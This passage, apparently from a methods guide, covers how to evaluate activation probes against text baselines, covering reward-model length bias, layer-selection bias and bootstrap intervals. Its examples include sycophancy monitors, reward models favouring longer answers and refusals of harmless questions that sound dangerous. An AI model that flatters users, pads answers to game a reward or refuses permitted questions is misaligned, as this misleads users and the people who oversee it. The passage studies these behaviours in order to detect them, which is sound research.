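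Length may partly be a proxy for content here. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the regression's measure of information, which counts numbers and capitalized words, was barely related to that perception, so the regression could not separate length from informativeness. Together, all 12 features explained only about 6% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, beyond what the choice of model and the order of the answers explained.

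The team detected requests for longer answers from 24% of participants and for shorter ones from 7%. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, so the preference for longer answers was at least partly deliberate. But the median answer was only 57 words and the ratings date from late 2023, so people who get much longer answers from today's models might well want shorter ones.

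### Removing length from training

If length is partly a cue and partly a sign of quality, removing its influence from training may do harm as well as good. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured both effects on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B. They used RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In the Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the Normal ones, the styles match, and in the Hard ones, the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that always preferred the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard.

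Their method, patterning, estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the reward model's loss on the three kinds of comparison. It then reweights the pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrains it. As a baseline, they set the weights using only each pair's difference in word count. The table gives accuracies from a single run of each version, with RewardBench 2 as a separate test.

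| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mean of the three | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 65.7% | 72.5% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 61.7% | 64.6% |

The length-only version overcorrected. It scored higher on Hard than on Easy, so it had acquired a bias towards plainer answers. It also lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2.

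Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune this baseline, and its formula shows how extreme it was. Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a pair's length difference (chosen minus rejected) exceeds the average. For pairs with z between −1 and 1, the weight was about

weight = 0.97 − 2.47z

and the other pairs kept a weight of 1. A negative weight means that training swaps the chosen and rejected answers. The baseline therefore reversed the human preference in every pair with z between 0.39 and 1. Patterning reversed only 5.3% of pairs.

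A gentler length rule might have come much closer to patterning's results. If all the baseline's effects shrank in proportion until its gain on Hard matched patterning's 12 points, it would lose about 17 points on Easy and 4 on RewardBench 2, compared with patterning's losses of 14 and 1.5. The real effects may not shrink in proportion, but the estimate suggests that the published comparison exaggerates how much patterning adds to a simple length correction.

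Reasoning models show more directly what a crude correction can cost. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, length is not a cue in the reward at all, yet training still makes the reasoning longer because more reasoning sometimes helps. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared several ways of limiting this on AIME24, a difficult mathematics competition, and MATH500, a set of mostly easier problems:

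| Length control | AIME24 score | Tokens | MATH500 score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 tokens | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 tokens | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| Multiplicative | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The stricter cut-off removed three quarters of the tokens on MATH500 with almost no drop in score, but it lowered the AIME24 score by 8.5 points. Much of the length was unnecessary on the easier problems but useful on the harder ones.

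The multiplicative method divides the reward by a number that grows with the answer's length relative to other answers to the same question:

new reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length)

A more common approach subtracts a penalty for length. If all of a model's attempts at a hard question are wrong, subtraction still gives the shortest attempt the highest reward, so the model learns to stop early. The multiplicative method gives every wrong answer zero reward, whatever its length. It scored three points higher than uncontrolled training on AIME24, which is about one problem out of 30, but used a third fewer tokens.

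Removing a length cue can also improve answers. Singhal and colleagues balanced their preference data so that, at each length difference, people had preferred the longer answer as often as the shorter one. On Stack, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. A model trained with the new reward wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, which won 57% of comparisons with the 257-token answers from standard RLHF. A judge's bias towards longer answers can't explain that result. But the same balancing left the WebGPT reward model at 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and on RLCD the correlation with length stayed at 0.62.

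Patterning hurt accuracy most on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. These comparisons pair a correct full answer with an incorrect refusal, so length is a legitimate clue to which is better. Over five runs, accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to 2,112 training pairs that patterning had given little weight, in which people had rejected a short refusal. When they restored those pairs to their normal weight, accuracy rose to 83.0%, and the overall gain on Hard stayed at about 14 points.

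## Choosing and reporting a baseline

The untuned length rule in the patterning experiment was too weak a control for the claim being tested. How strong a control should be depends on which rival explanations the claim has to exclude.

### What each baseline can compute

| Baseline | What it can use | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | How common each label is | The score reflects imbalanced labels |
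| Length | One number per text | One class has longer texts |
| Word counts | Which words occur | The classes differ in vocabulary or topic |
| Word and character n-grams | Short phrases, word fragments, punctuation | The classes differ in stock phrases or layout |
| Averaged input embeddings | Similarities between words, learned in pretraining | Word meanings or familiar names are enough |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | Words in context | Any model's general sense of topic and tone is enough |
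| Language model reading the text | Potentially anything in the text | A careful reader could infer the label |

Baselines further down the table can use more information from the text, though they don't always score higher. Researchers can stop at the n-gram baseline if they claim only that a probe detects more than vocabulary. They need to include the baseline in the last row if they claim that activations contain information a reader of the text would miss.

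A tie with a strong language model means something different from a tie with a shallow baseline. If a large model reading the transcript matches a probe, both may be using the meaning of the conversation. The tie shows only that a monitor can perform the task as well without the activations.

Results also depend on how the language model is used. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that check a case against a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. They crossed two rules with two scenarios in each of 200 templates, so that each rule and each scenario occurs once with each verdict. TF-IDF scored exactly 0.500. A language model that had to answer in a single token scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 on a sample of 160 cases when it could reason step by step. A researcher who tried only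 the single-token version might have concluded that the answer wasn't in the text.

Some rival explanations need a control that isn't in the table. Sadhu's team also predicted violations with the direction in the model's activations that separates positive from negative film reviews. This sentiment direction averaged 0.914 over 20 areas of regulation, compared with 0.896 for TF-IDF and 0.952 for the team's own probe, and it was the strongest control in 14 of the 20. Part of the probe's score may therefore come from the negative tone of cases that describe violations, which TF-IDF had not fully captured.

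### Controlling for too much

A baseline over-controls when it contains the label itself or a legitimate part of the concept. The first case is easy to spot. When Kazei trained a probe to predict whether a question concerned events after the training cutoff, the benchmark's category for each question gave the answer, so Kazei left that baseline out of the comparison. Sahoo and colleagues, however, used a correction for format that contained the label.

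A shallow feature is harder to judge when it may be a legitimate part of the concept. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, found that longer replies tended to receive higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18 overall and above 0.5 in two of the seven prompt categories. The judges may have favoured length, or flattery may take more words. In one category, where the most sycophantic replies were short and effusive, the correlation was −0.16, which is evidence against the judges just rewarding length. If flattery does take more words, a researcher who keeps only replies of equal length excludes the longest flattering replies and studies a narrower behaviour.

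*ObserverBench* (2026) dropped a task for a related reason. The task was to distinguish unsafe assistance from harmless discussion of the same security topic, and both TF-IDF and a linear probe solved it. Removing the directions associated with the words also removed the signal, but this was bound to happen because the words and the label could not be separated in that data. It doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of safety. The later experiments kept the requested action fixed and varied whether the user had authorization for it.

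Most of the harm from over-control comes when researchers subtract a feature or match the classes on it. Reporting that word counts reach 0.92 is accurate whatever the words mean, but it would be wrong to conclude that only the remaining few hundredths belong to the concept. Eisenstein's test is useful before removing a feature. If changing the feature alone would change the correct label, it belongs in the data.

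### Controlling for too little

Under-control means that the baseline could have done better if it had been set up well. It may have had too few labels, as the word classifier for toxicity did with 500 examples, no tuning, or too many features for its data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) simulated a test for whether a model has seen benchmark questions in training. The simulated model had not seen them, and the two sets of questions differed only on the surface. The test compared the model's best layer with a surface baseline.

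| Features in the baseline | Baseline's accuracy | False reports of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53.0% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 98.8% |

The larger baselines had to find the same signal among more features with the same few hundred examples, so they may have been less thorough controls than they looked. A researcher can check whether a baseline has too few labels by also training it on half of them. If it scores higher with all the labels than with half, it would probably improve with more, and the margin over it is too large.

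A few rules prevent most unfair comparisons:

1. Give the probe and the baseline the same labels and the same text. If the probe's activations come from the end of a conversation, the baseline should get the whole conversation.
2. Train and test both on the same folds, with all versions of one prompt in the same fold. In one of Braun's simulations, estimating the baseline on half as many items as the probe raised the rate of false positives from 6.7% to 21.7%.
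3. Tune both equally. If the probe can choose among 30 layers, the baseline should be able to choose its n-gram lengths, vocabulary size and penalty, also using only training data.
4. Try several baselines and report the strongest. McKenzie and colleagues tried plain word counts as well as TF-IDF, and logistic regression as well as a support vector machine, before reporting the best combination.
5. Write down the list of baselines and the criterion for success before running anything.

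The last rule made a difference for Sadhu and colleagues. They had decided in advance that their probe had to significantly beat the strongest baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas. An early calculation gave 13. They then found that their code had silently dropped the film-review baseline, and that a rounding error had let one area pass. The corrected count was 11, so they reported that the probe had failed.

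### The best of 30 layers

Even a fair baseline can lose to a probe by chance if the researcher tries many layers and reports the best. Suppose that neither the activations nor the text contain any information about a label that is true half the time. On 100 test examples, every classifier is then guessing, and its accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give the expected accuracy of the best of t independent guessers on n examples:

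expected best = (1/n) × sum over k of k × \[F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t\]

Here F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k answers right. The expected best score is about 55% for four guessers and 60% for 30. A researcher who subtracts the best score of four baselines from the best score of 30 layers should therefore expect a margin of about five points by chance alone.

Real layers are not independent, since each one makes a small change to the one before. Let s be the standard deviation of one classifier's accuracy, and suppose that chance errors correlate at ρ_L between any two layers and at ρ_B between any two baselines. With a normal approximation,

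expected margin ≈ s × (2.04 × √(1 − ρ_L) − 1.03 × √(1 − ρ_B))

The expected maximum of independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.04 for 30 draws and 1.03 for four. The last two columns give the margin in percentage points.

| ρ_L | ρ_B | 100 test examples | 1,000 test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

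In the last row, the layers are so similar that the best of four varied baselines gains more from chance than the best of 30 layers does. But the bias is usually positive, and it also occurs when there is a signal. If every layer and every baseline has a true accuracy of 85%, s is 3.6 points for 100 examples and the same formula applies.

Measurements of the bias vary about as much as the table suggests. Kazei's probe gained an average of 0.6 points by chance across shuffles of the labels, and more than 1.3 points in 5% of them. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found a bias of at most 0.010 in AUROC. But *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models trained on brain recordings, found that choosing the layer on the test data inflated the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat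 the model's output only because of this choice.

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer by cross-validation within the training data, then test that layer once on held-out data. *From Encoding to Generation* did this for its emotion probe. The chosen layer scored 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on the 800 held-out texts. Some of that drop is probably selection bias, but a two-point difference on 800 texts could also be chance.

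If there is too little data for a separate test set, researchers can shuffle the labels many times and repeat the whole analysis, including the search over layers. With B shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (B + 1)

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, shuffled the labels on 45 pairs of true and false sentences 200 times and took the best AUROC across 29 layers each time. These scores averaged 0.588, and 5% of them were above 0.664. The score with the real labels was 0.938, which none of the shuffles reached, so p was 1/201. A score of 0.62 on the same data would have meant almost nothing, because it is close to the average for shuffled labels.

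Every layer needs the same label shuffle. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026), which probes representations of proteins, points out that separate shuffles would destroy the correlation between neighbouring layers. Each shuffle must also repeat the search for the best analysis. In *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, Alve (2026) simulated studies that chose the best of eight analyses when there was no real effect. Shuffling labels only after the choice gave false positives in 24% of the studies, compared with 4% when each shuffle repeated the search. Each figure comes from only about 25 simulated studies, but the difference is in the expected direction.

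Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe or the text baseline predicts them at all. Because shuffling destroys the signal for both, it can't test whether the probe predicts them better than the baseline does.

### Intervals for a margin

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a margin could vary with a different sample of test examples:

1. Score every test example with both the probe and the baseline.
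2. Draw as many examples as there are in the test set, at random and with replacement, keeping each example's two scores together.
3. Compute both AUROCs on this sample and subtract.
4. Repeat about 2,000 times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

Keeping the scores together matters because the two methods tend to find the same examples hard. If the standard errors are s_p for the probe and s_b for the baseline, and their errors correlate at r, then

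standard error of the margin = √(s_p² + s_b² − 2 × r × s_p × s_b)

Comparing two separate intervals ignores the last term, so it makes the margin look less certain than it is.

A fixed tolerance is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of sycophancy in reasoning models, treats a probe and TF-IDF as tied if their accuracies are within two points. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of the examples, the 95% interval for a small difference in accuracy is about ±2 points with 1,000 test examples, but ±4.4 points with 200. The study's difference of about 15 points for one Llama model is well outside either range.

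The bootstrap should resample independent units. Alve simulated sensor recordings in which each participant contributed 8 to 30 segments. In simulations with no effect, resampling segments produced false positives 68% to 80% of the time, while resampling participants did so 10% to 17% of the time. Ten rewrites of one conversation are like ten segments from one participant, so a researcher should draw or leave out all ten together.

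Repeated subsampling can also give too narrow a range. Kazei drew 30 balanced subsamples of the questions about events before Llama's training cutoff, and the correctness probe's margin ranged from 5.2 to 19.5 points. But Llama had answered only 57 of these questions incorrectly, so every subsample included all 57. A bootstrap over the questions, with a somewhat simpler analysis, gave an interval from −2.0 to 8.5 points.

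The participant bootstrap still raised too many false alarms because it kept the trained classifiers fixed. Its interval therefore left out the variation that different training data would have caused. Cross-validation adds to the problem because the folds share most of their training data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) ran its whole analysis on pure noise and found that cross-validated AUROCs varied more than the textbook formula predicts.

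The baseline is an estimate and has its own uncertainty. Braun had one apparently significant result on a real model, with p = 0.0075, but that calculation treated the baseline as exact. Including the baseline's uncertainty raised p to 0.0745.

### When the probe ties or loses

When a probe ties with or trails the text baseline, conditional probing can show whether the probe still adds information. A simple version adds only the probe's score to the baseline's features. The test is less useful when the probe is already well ahead, because the combination is then bound to beat the text baseline. McKenzie's team found that combining their probe with a language model that reads the text often beat either one alone. The clear exception was a small prompted model, Gemma-3-1B, which made the combination much worse than the probe alone.

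Two precautions make the result easier to trust. The probe's score for each training example should come from a probe that was not trained on that example, since otherwise the combined model learns to rely too much on the probe's scores. The researcher should also try combining the text baseline with a second text classifier. Averaging two imperfect classifiers can reduce noise even if both use the same cue, so the probe should improve the baseline more than the second text classifier does.

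### A worked case

In an invented example, a team trains a sycophancy probe and tests it on 200 new conversations, half of which end with the model giving in to the user. The probe has an AUROC of 0.95. TF-IDF on the whole conversation reaches 0.92, and length alone reaches 0.70 because the model's replies tend to be longer when it doesn't give in. The team chose the probe's layer and tuned TF-IDF using only training data.

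Length is too weak to explain 0.95 by itself, but it may add something to the words, since TF-IDF software usually rescales every text to the same total. The formula that Tsatsos uses to convert an AUROC into a distance between the classes gives 1.99 for TF-IDF and 0.74 for length. If their errors are independent, the distances combine like the sides of a right triangle:

√(1.99² + 0.74²) = 2.12

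This corresponds to an AUROC of 0.93, so the margin over the strongest text baseline is 0.02 and not 0.03.

With 100 conversations of each kind, the standard errors are about 0.016 for the probe and 0.019 for the text baseline. If the errors of the two correlate at 0.6, the standard error of the margin is 0.016 and its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.05. Four times as many conversations would halve the interval's width, and its lower end would be just above zero. So far, the team knows that the text is nearly enough to predict the labels in this data, but not whether the probe uses the same words.

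To find out, the team writes conversations in which the wording suggests the opposite of what the model does. In some, the model apologizes but holds firm: "Sorry for the confusion, and you're right that many people think so, but the capital is Canberra." In others, it gives in without any of the usual phrases: "Sydney, then. I'll put that down as the capital." To control for the effects of rewriting, the team also rewrites conversations without reversing the cue. In both new sets, the two classes have equal lengths.

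| Test set | Length | TF-IDF | Probe, outcome A | Probe, outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Rewritten, usual wording | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Rewritten, reversed wording | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

TF-IDF's score fell to 0.25, which confirms that the cue is reversed. It scored 0.90 on the other rewritten set, so rewriting alone did little to lower its performance.

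In outcome A, the probe hardly depends on the wording that TF-IDF had learned. The team can conclude that the probe detects whether the reply accepts the user's claim, or something else that correlates with acceptance in both sets of texts. The team can't yet conclude that the activations contain information a reader would miss. If a language model reading the same conversations scores 0.97, the probe's advantage is that it takes little compute to run.

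In outcome B, the probe relies mostly on the same phrases as TF-IDF, so its score of 0.95 on the original data is not evidence that the model represents sycophancy. The activations may still contain such a representation, because the training data let the probe succeed without it. The team could train a new probe on conversations in which apologies and phrases of agreement are equally common in both classes, then test it on reversed examples written by someone else. The existing probe would be a poor monitor, since it tends to rate a polite correction as more sycophantic than a blunt reply that gives in to the user.
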